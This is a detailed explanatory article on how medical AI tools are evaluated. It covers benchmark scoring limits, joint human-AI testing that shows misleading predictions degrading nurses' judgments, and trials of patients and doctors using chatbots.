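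Most situations are somewhere in between. A common approximation divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With ten wordings per scenario and ρ of 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.5%. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this problem by keeping each patient's encounters together when they calculated their margins of error.

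Some failures affect every patient at once. If the laboratory changes the code for its blood count, the score may be wrong for every patient that morning, and testing on any number of older records would not have revealed the problem.

### Exams, conversations and machine graders

A tester can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient, but open-ended answers are harder to mark. Many developers therefore start with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which have agreed answers and a familiar pass mark. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and a short list of options. A patient who types "my chest feels funny" supplies neither, so the chatbot has to choose what to ask next.

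HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes how 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should contain or deducts points for something harmful. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers, and OpenAI compared its marks with doctors'.

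This kind of marking can reward an answer that leaves out the most important point. In an invented example, a man describes a heart attack. The criteria give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance now and 5 each for explaining the likely cause, listing warning signs and using plain language. An answer that omits the ambulance but does the rest scores 15 out of 25, or 60%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, as corrected on September 22.

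| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus, using criteria that several doctors agreed on | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, on tasks for clinicians | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Astra's answers on the Professional test averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Small differences in score mean little. The company Vellum reported a Professional score of 63.4 for Astra at launch, before OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the test. Correcting the error raised the score by 1.3 points, as much as the difference between the two models on the original HealthBench. OpenAI now thinks that the original test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the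 best models and recommends the Professional version.

An average score also doesn't show how much the answers vary. Suppose two chatbots each handle 95% of emergencies correctly. The first is always right on 90 scenarios out of 100 and right half the time on the other ten. The second has a 95% chance of being right on each attempt at any scenario. If each chatbot attempts every scenario five times, the first will get all five answers right on about 90 scenarios and the second on about 77. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average, and that models were unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information. Newer models may vary less, but the average scores in the table don't show whether they do. Testers should ask each dangerous question many times and report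 the worst answer as well as the average.

Leaked questions push scores up. If a model has seen 20% of the questions in training and gets all of those right, but only 70% of the rest, it will score 76%, even though its true figure for new patients is 70%. HealthBench is exposed to this because it is public. The safest remedy is a private set of questions written after the model was trained. Rewording old questions helps less, since the model may still recognize the case.

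The mix of cases matters as much as their number. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the Professional test contains 3.5 times the normal share of the hardest conversations, and that doctors were trying to find weaknesses in about a third of the examples. This is a good way to compare models, but the score does not estimate how a model will perform in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot scores 80 on ordinary cases and 40 on hard ones. If 10% of real cases are hard, its average in use is 76. On a test where 35% are hard, it scores 66. A test with too few hard cases would give a score that is too high, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

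Machine graders make errors too. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, a grader that spots 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest will flag 377 answers, nearly four times the true number, and still miss 20 dangerous ones. Its marks could nevertheless agree with doctors' about 97% of the time. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of healthcare AI systems that look up documents before answering. Of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge, only 15 reported any measure to control its biases. Of the 94 with human markers, only 26 reported how well the markers agreed.

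### What reporting standards make visible

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for studies of models that predict or diagnose disease. Researchers who follow it report where and when the data came from, whom they left out, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values and how they chose the sample size. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 version for language models, adds details such as the exact model version, the prompts, the settings that control how much answers vary, and who or what graded the answers.

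Both Wong, Currey and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI. The four-site study includes details that an advertisement giving only the AUROC would leave out. It reports that the hospitals had retrained the model and that 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases had no usable score. It also reports that the definition of sepsis counted only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the software missed would not appear as an error.

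The checklists do not set a minimum standard for a model's performance, so a researcher can follow every item while reporting on a poor model. They also do not require developers to publish anything. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's own accuracy figures on a product that 731 hospitals were using. A buyer can ask for a completed checklist before signing a contract. It should also ask who ran the tests, since Park and colleagues recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools.

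### What a software test can settle

A software test is most decisive when the result is bad. If a sepsis score ranks patients little better than chance before anyone suspects an infection, a hospital has no reason to train nurses to use it. A hospital may also reject a product that passed elsewhere if it performs worse in local validation.

A good result justifies testing the product with users. Zhao and colleagues found that 89% of the studies they reviewed included only tests done outside clinical work. The 2026 study of the Epic model was not designed to measure whether using the model reduced deaths. It suggests that a nurse's check at the bedside could separate correct alarms from false ones. This is plausible, but the accuracy of the check depends on the nurse. At Michigan's threshold, about seven of every eight patients who set off the alarm do not develop sepsis, and the hospital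 would have to observe nurses at work to learn how carefully they examine the one who does.

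## Testing people and AI together on prepared cases

When seven in eight alarms are false, the patient whose alarm is real depends on nurses who still check every alarm carefully. A developer or hospital can study how well nurses do this, without putting anyone at risk, by asking them to judge the records of past patients with and without the AI tool and comparing their judgments with what happened. Choosing the cases is difficult, because if the tool is right about nearly all of them, the test shows how nurses use good advice but very little about how they handle bad advice.

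One method for dealing with this problem is Joint Activity Testing, which researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory developed in 2020, mainly for medicine and defense. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe how testers measure how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. The result is a curve or a set of scores, not a single figure.

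### The procedure

For a tool that predicts medical emergencies, the test has five steps:

1. Choose real past cases with known outcomes.
2. Run the AI on them, and rank the cases by how right or misleading its output is.
3. Recruit people who resemble the intended users.
4. Have them judge the cases with and without the tool.
5. Compare the two sets of judgments separately for cases where the AI does well, middling and badly.

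Ranking is simple when the AI gives a percentage. The figures in this table are invented.

| AI performance | Prediction for a patient who had an emergency | Prediction for a patient who did not | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 10% | Whether good advice improves judgment |
| Mediocre | 50% | 50% | Whether vague advice helps or distracts |
| Poor | 10% | 90% | Whether users notice an error and recover from it |

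Testers should use the AI's real outputs where they can. Making up a false score for an easy case is quicker, but it may test users on errors the product would never make instead of its actual ones.

### The Ohio State study

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) applied the method to a tool that warns nurses of imminent emergencies. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The students were mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

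Each participant played the part of a nurse monitoring patients remotely and reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. For each case, the screen showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The participant then rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Accurate ratings would be high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

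The researchers compared four conditions:

- no AI
- a prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations, in which the AI highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers' article for general readers, gives the main results. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

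According to a caption in the article, these percentages express the change in nurses' concern relative to how well nurses told emergency patients from the others without AI. Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. If that gap measures how well they tell the patients apart, a 60% improvement is a shift of 2.4 points in the right direction, for example from 7 to 9.4 for an emergency patient. A 108% decline is a shift of 4.3 points in the wrong direction, from 7 to 2.7. Nurses given a badly misleading prediction would then worry slightly less about an emergency patient than unaided nurses worry about other patients.

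So a figure of −100% does not mean that every judgment was wrong or that errors doubled. It also does not show how many emergencies were missed, because participants rated their concern and did not decide whether to call a doctor. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 5 may still go to the bedside.

Used alone, the annotations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as the predictions did, but their effect was weaker. Adding them to a prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that its effect "roundly overwhelmed" that of the annotations. A less prominent bar might have given the annotations more influence, but a developer can't assume that an explanation will alert users to a bad prediction.

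The nurses and the algorithm had different strengths, and the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy. Yet participants who saw misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that they did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not think that participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

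This result undermines a common way of calculating how many hazards a person and an AI will catch together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats the two as barriers that a hazard must get past. If the person catches 80% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, both miss only 20% × 30%, or 6%, so together they catch 94%. But this assumes that the person searches as carefully with the AI as without it. If there are 100 hazards and the AI misses 30, a person who still finds 80% of those 30 misses six. A person who is reassured when the AI flags nothing might find only 30% of them and miss 21, one more than the 20 they would have missed working alone. Joint testing measures the percentage of the AI's misses that the person catches, which the calculation only assumes.

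### How an average can hide the harm

This example uses the midpoints of the study's two ranges and an invented mix of cases. A tool improves nurses' judgments by 60% in nine cases out of ten and makes them 108% worse in the tenth. The average effect is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about +43%. A buyer who sees only that average would consider the tool a clear success, without learning that it badly misleads nurses about one patient in ten.

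The average turns negative only when misleading cases make up more than 60 / (60 + 108), or about 36%, of the total. A tool could therefore mislead its users on a third of their patients and still show an average benefit.

Accepting some harm in exchange for a larger benefit can be reasonable, and averages are useful for comparing the two. But an average gives every percentage point the same weight. Raising a nurse's concern about a patient from 7 to 9 may change nothing if the nurse was already going to call a doctor, while lowering it from 7 to 3 could delay treatment by hours. In the illustration, the benefit disappears if each point of decline in the badly misled judgments does five times as much harm as each point of improvement in the others does good (54 / 10.8 = 5). A hospital can weigh these harms and benefits only if it has separate results for each level of AI performance.

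### The proposed minimum requirements

Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical settings. Testers should measure how people and the AI perform together, and they should use a range of challenging cases that includes strong, mediocre and poor AI performance.

Many researchers and regulators already accept the requirement to test people and AI together, and *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends that studies also measure how long doctors take to decide. The requirement to use prepared cases is less familiar and probably more important, because a developer could test hundreds of nurses on typical patients, report an average improvement, and never discover what happens when the tool is wrong.

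In AI Frontiers, the researchers add a third rule, that patching alone does not make a system safe. No test can cover every situation, and a patch can introduce new faults. They want evaluations to focus on helping professionals recognize and recover from AI failures.

Developers should still fix the faults they find, such as a sepsis score that goes wrong whenever an oxygen reading is missing. But if nurses failed to notice the wrong scores, fixing this fault won't help them notice the next one. The first principle on a preliminary list of design principles from Rayo's laboratory is that a machine should show people how it is mismatched to the actual situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. Designers can partly achieve this. For example, a screen that shows the age of each blood result lets a nurse see that the score relies on yesterday's count.

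Neither requirement specifies how good the results must be. A company could meet both of Morey and colleagues' requirements, find that its tool makes nurses' judgment much worse, and still sell it.

### Objections and the authors' replies

Nearly all the participants were students, who may trust a computer more than experienced nurses would. The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience, and they argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much experience helps.

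Other studies offer some support. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalyzed data from several experiments, including one in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin cases. On the five cases where the AI gave wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. In a similar experiment with 244 non-experts judging art, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 125 clinicians who saw wrong AI predictions made less accurate treatment decisions than clinicians did without AI. Professionals can be misled too, but the effect on them may differ in size from the one in the Ohio State study.

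The small number of cases is a more serious weakness. Rayo points out that most of his laboratory's earlier studies had 20 to 30 participants, and that 462 gives the team high confidence in its findings. That addresses concern about the number of participants, but their roughly 4,600 judgments all concerned the same ten patients. If the cases were spread evenly over three levels of AI performance, each level would contain only three or four patients, and one unusual patient could change the result even if many more students took part.

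The worst results come from deliberately extreme cases. The researchers defend including them on the grounds that averages hide rare, severe failures, which safety-critical industries need to know about before deployment. That is a good reason to include such cases, but it does not make −108% an estimate of what the tool would do on an ordinary day. To estimate that, a hospital needs to know how often the AI is badly wrong about its own patients, which it can learn from local validation or a silent trial.

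No real patients were at risk, and it is hard to say which way this affects the results. Nurses on a ward can examine the patient or ask a colleague, so they might catch errors that the participants missed, but they may also be tired and busy and catch fewer. The researchers propose their test as a step before deployment, so the test does not have to resolve this uncertainty, which will remain until someone observes nurses at work.

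The study also used one basic screen design. Morey and colleagues built the tools to represent healthcare applications now in use and have made the coding data for them public, so other researchers could replace the red bar with a plain number and find out how much of the harm came from the display. Until someone does this, a developer with a different screen should not assume that its users will do equally badly, or any better.

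The researchers acknowledge that joint tests require expertise and are slower and more expensive than running software on stored cases. They are developing software to prepare test cases and a step-by-step guide to simpler analyses, so that teams can test early, when changing a product is still cheap. They also say that every technology they have tested looked impressive in isolation, and that their tests helped organizations decide whether to accept it, reject it or invest further. If a tool's safety depends on nurses catching its mistakes, cost is a poor reason to skip the test, because the alternative is to find out whether they catch them while treating patients.

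### Evidence from other experiments and sectors

No independent team appears to have repeated the Ohio State study using the same method. Liu's reanalysis of five public experiments, with 1,074 participants in total, comes closest. It compares people's performance with how they did before the AI advice, or before the AI got worse.

One of the experiments used chess problems. For one group, the AI's advice was right on 80% of the first 20 problems and 20% of the last ten. Before the change, participants chose a good move on about 70% of problems. This fell to 21% for the next five problems and recovered only to 33% for the last five. In this group, 48 people had done well enough before the change to be compared with their own earlier results, and about four of them got back to 90% of their earlier level. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, did not show the same drop.

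The chess result is a warning about drift, because people who have learned to rely on an accurate tool may be slow to notice when it gets worse. But part of the fall in performance is the loss of the useful advice participants had been getting from an accurate AI, so the fall alone does not show that they did worse than they would have without any AI.

Most evidence from other sectors comes from the laboratory that developed the method. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing*, a notice about a 2021 conference poster, mentions applications in four domains. Morey and Rayo name healthcare and intelligence analysis as fields of use. The university also markets the method, and its *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* suggests that companies could use it for cockpit systems, self-driving vehicles and assembly robots. These proposed uses are not test results. In AI Frontiers, the researchers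 say that each of their tests has revealed significant vulnerabilities. This could be strong support for the method or a reason to want a test by someone with no stake in it.

An experiment on hiring suggests something similar. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of different quality to help them judge job applications. He concluded that the AI that performs best alone does not necessarily give the best joint result, because people may put in less effort when the AI is better. A developer that improves its model should therefore repeat the test with users, even if the new version is more accurate in every software test.

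The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) described some methods for testing how teams cope at the limits of an AI's competence as promising but in need of more development and validation. That still seems fair. There is good evidence that misleading AI makes people's judgments worse, but little evidence yet that test results on prepared cases predict how often staff will make mistakes on a ward.

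### Choosing the cases

Cases should come from the intended use and include the mistakes that would do the most harm. The FDA recommends a use-related risk analysis, which lists all the tasks a user performs and identifies the critical ones. Developers may already have this analysis if they follow its current guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). For the sepsis alert, a critical task is noticing that a patient with a low score is getting worse, so the test needs several such patients.

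Radiology offers a partial model. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. According to a summary by DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, several readers examine many images both with and without the software, and the FDA encourages developers to set their hypotheses, endpoints and statistical methods in advance. Developers may include extra cases of particular kinds if they take care to avoid bias. But a set with more cancer patients may still contain few images that the AI gets wrong, so a reader study meets the second Ohio State requirement only if it includes enough of the AI's errors and reports them separately.

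If the AI is wrong too often in the test, such as on one in three patients, users will soon become suspicious and may do better than they would with a tool that is usually right. The art and dermatology experiments used five misleading cases out of 24. Testers can also place the misleading cases after a run of good advice and not tell participants the correct answers during the session.

### Comparing work with and without the tool

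Testers need to know how well people judge the same cases unaided. In one of the experiments that Liu reanalyzed, 258 people planned trips with help from an AI. Their accuracy on cases with misleading advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six conditions, but most of this variation was there before they saw the advice. Their average accuracy on these cases was 47% before the advice and 46% afterwards. Without the earlier measurements, testers could have concluded that the advice did much more damage in some conditions than in others.

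One way to make this comparison is to ask each person for an answer before and after showing them the AI's advice, which requires fewer participants. However, someone who has already committed to an answer may think more carefully about the advice than a nurse who sees the AI's score on opening the record. The other way is to give the same cases to some people with the tool and others without it, which is better for products that show their output immediately.

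Having each participant switch back and forth between working with and without the tool can bias the comparison, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Someone who has just used the tool on ten patients may judge the eleventh without it differently than if they had never used it. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance in their review, only 51 addressed how behavior changes after repeated use.

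They recommend assigning some people to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different points. Suppose that by the fortieth case, nurses who have never had the tool judge 70% of patients correctly, nurses using it for the first time 80%, nurses who have had it throughout 74%, and nurses who have just lost it 65%. The tool's immediate benefit is 10 points, but habitual use has reduced it to 4 and made nurses five points worse at working unaided. A short test with a new tool would find only the 10-point gain.

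This design needs more people, because each schedule needs at least one person and ideally many. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that testers with few participants may prefer to have each person work either always with the tool or always without it. This measures the overall effect more efficiently but cannot separate its parts. The Ohio State participants reviewed only ten cases each, so their results are weak evidence of how nurses perform after using a tool for months.

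### Sample size and pass mark

Joint tests have two sample sizes, the number of people and the number of cases. Suppose the effect of misleading advice varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the advice is misleading in three cases, the standard error from the choice of cases alone is 40/√3, or about 23 points, however many people take part. With 12 such cases, it falls to about 12 points.

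A developer of the sepsis alert could prepare 12 misleading cases and show each nurse four of them among 24 patients. With 90 nurses, half of them using the alert, 15 would judge each misleading case with the alert and 15 without it. At three minutes a patient, the test would take 108 hours of nurses' time. That is modest for a product that will monitor thousands of patients, although preparing the cases and analyzing the results would take more time.

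The test would yield 360 judgments of misleading cases, 180 in each group. Assuming about half the nurses recognize the emergencies, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 10 percentage points if all the judgments are independent. It is about 15 points if judgments by the same nurse, or of the same patient, are similar enough to halve the effective sample. The developer would need about nine times as many judgments, spread over more patients and more nurses, to reduce the margin from 15 points to 5. A test of realistic size can therefore detect a collapse like the one at Ohio State, but it cannot rule out a small harm.

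The pass mark needs at least two parts. In the art experiment, people who were more accurate despite misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the advice was correct, probably because some of them ignored the AI. A tool that everyone ignored would pass a test that used only misleading cases. For the sepsis alert, the developer might require that nurses recognize at least 5 percentage points more emergencies with the tool than without it when the score is right, and that they do no more than 20 points worse with it when the score is badly wrong. The second limit should apply to the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, not just the average result.

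A hospital can use those limits to estimate how many patients a tool would help or harm. Suppose its wards have 1,000 emergencies a year, and a silent trial shows that the score is badly misleading for 50 of them. A tool that barely meets the limits would help nurses recognize about 47 more emergencies among the other 950, but cause them to miss ten they would otherwise have caught. Some hospitals would accept that tradeoff, and others would send the tool back for a redesign. If the score were badly misleading for 250 emergencies, the same tool would help nurses catch about 37 more but cause them to miss 50, and no hospital should accept it.

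## Checking whether clinicians and patients use AI advice well

A sepsis alert uses the patient's record and gives a nurse one number. A chatbot has only what the user types, and it may answer with a page of text that the user must turn into a decision. Even a chatbot with excellent medical knowledge can therefore leave people no better off than they would be without it. Developers can find out whether it helps only by having real users hold whole conversations and checking what they decide at the end.

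### The Oxford experiment with the public

Researchers at Oxford ran such a test in autumn 2024, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

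The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
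|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 47% figure comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the study. The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

The right-hand column matters more for safety than the fall from 95% to under 35%, the study's most quoted result, because someone who goes to the emergency department without knowing the name of their illness will still get treatment. In that column, the chatbots made no measurable difference to users' choices. The models alone were right only 56% of the time, so better communication could have improved those choices only to a limited extent. In all four groups, people tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was.

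### Where the conversations failed

Correct information was lost in two places. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% of its conversations with users. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answers. On average, the models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

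The researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

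A doctor would ask questions, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, found that a good symptom-checking app raised laypeople's accuracy from 53% to 65%, whereas a language model left it unchanged at about 54%. Symptom apps usually ask users a series of questions, which may explain the difference, but the experiment compared whole products and cannot isolate the reason.

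### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Testing with people is slow, so developers often have a second language model play the patient. The Oxford team tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, well above the rates for real participants.

The Oxford simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult, so a developer could not correct its inflated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. If simulated users had matched real ones, a scenario's human score would have risen by about one percentage point for each extra point in its simulated score. It rose by only 0.2 to 0.33 points for choosing the right action, depending on the model, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations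 of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

One likely reason is that a simulated patient has the entire scenario in its instructions and can describe it clearly, while a real patient forgets things or gives up on a long answer. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were too cooperative, knew more than the people they stood in for, and understated differences between groups. It also cites a study in which people and their simulated "twins" showed similar patterns, so simulation may work for some questions.

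Simulation is still a cheap way to find faults before recruiting anyone. *SIM-UT* (2026) built simulated patients from real conversations to test triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. It concluded that this reduces but does not eliminate the failures that reach real users. The study also shows how hard it can be to grade a chatbot's triage decisions. When a chatbot sent a patient with vaginal bleeding to a clinician's review instead of emergency care, the evaluators called the decision one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

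### What is known about newer chatbots

The models in the Oxford study are long out of date, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with members of the public and 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do any better.

The closest evidence comes from a test without human users. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients who open with a vague message (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together could mean a life-threatening emergency. All three models replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

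In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to zero. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or medication. The models did best when the patient opened with chest pain, so the danger seems greatest when the first message sounds harmless. Four cases show that the problem exists but are too few to show how common it is.

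*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports interviews in which laypeople valued a chatbot that asked about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Developers therefore need not assume that questions will drive users away.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated health feature, in January 2026. Hua and colleagues report that, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, it advised care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in response that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures. Neither test included patients, so settling that dispute would not show whether people with emergencies go to hospital after using the product.

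### Doctors using language models

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half of the doctors used GPT-4 and half used conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76, against 74 for the others. GPT-4 alone scored about 92, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. One of the researchers, Adam Rodman, found that doctors tended to dismiss GPT-4's suggestions when they disagreed with the model, eWeek reported.

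Later trials have been more favorable. In 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care. Those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, spent about two minutes longer on each case, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The same year, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a chatbot designed to compare its reasoning with theirs, and using it improved their diagnoses.

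Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered a question, saw the answer and citations from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answer. The doctors made 736 of these decisions, and CORA's own score can be calculated from them.

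| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The tasks and scoring differ between rows, so the scores are not comparable across them. In each row, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors using it, although the difference in the Everett trial was not statistically significant. The gain in the last row may be slightly too high, because some doctors might have corrected themselves on a second look without any advice.

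### What happens when the advice is wrong

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of bad AI advice by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. A biased model might, for example, favor pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

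*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarizes a similar result from 223 doctors and nurses who assessed wounds. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, and wrong advice made decisions significantly less accurate. Longer work experience gave some protection. The Ohio State study included too few licensed nurses to measure this effect.

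Doctors in the CORA study did not simply defer to the AI. They switched to its answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Overall, seeing the AI's answer led them to correct 110 errors and abandon 23 correct answers.

When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept the correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. The difference is still large enough that anyone selling a chatbot with references should test for it.

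### How well the proposed safeguards work

Developers often list explanations, confidence scores, training or warnings as controls against overreliance. The evidence for these controls is too weak for developers to count on any of them without testing it in their own product.

Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive without reliably showing when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. When the model was biased, the highlights could fall on areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians. Their accuracy still fell by 9 percentage points with the highlights, compared with 11 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI system with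 explanations helped junior clinicians choose insulin doses more accurately. Senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed but their confidence rose, which may make them less likely to ask a colleague.

Confidence scores can change how much people rely on a tool, but a single accuracy figure changes their reliance on good and bad advice alike. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. The AI was right about 93% of the time, but the researchers gave participants different figures for its accuracy. When participants believed it was 70% accurate instead of 95%, their odds of answering correctly were 17% lower if the AI was right and about 44% higher if it was wrong. Giving no figure worked at least as well, with about 55% higher odds when the AI was wrong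 and no clear loss when it was right. Face matching is very different from medicine, but the result is a reason to test a medical tool's display with and without an accuracy figure.

A score for each case could help more, because it might warn users about the patients the AI is more likely to get wrong. But the score would have to be low when the AI is wrong, and the Ohio State nurses were misled by high-confidence percentages for individual patients.

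Some evidence from outside medicine supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment on judging the nutrition of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first, including one that asked for an initial answer, reduced overreliance on the AI. Participants disliked the designs that worked best. The evidence among doctors is weaker. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who gave their own first (82%), but they measured accuracy overall, not on cases where the AI's advice was wrong. All the doctors in the CORA study gave their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones. Even so, asking clinicians to decide first lets a hospital record both answers and count how often the AI changes a clinician's mind for the worse.

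Hospitals neglect training more often than any other safeguard. The doctors in the 2024 trial had no explicit training in using ChatGPT. ITPro Today reported Goh's view that a course covering its pitfalls could help, which is plausible, but training did not prevent overreliance in a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half then received ChatGPT's diagnoses with errors inserted into three of six cases, and scored about 14 percentage points lower than the half who received the diagnoses unaltered. Part of this gap arose because the first group lost the help that the unaltered advice gave the second. The trial also had no untrained group, so the gap may have been larger without the training.

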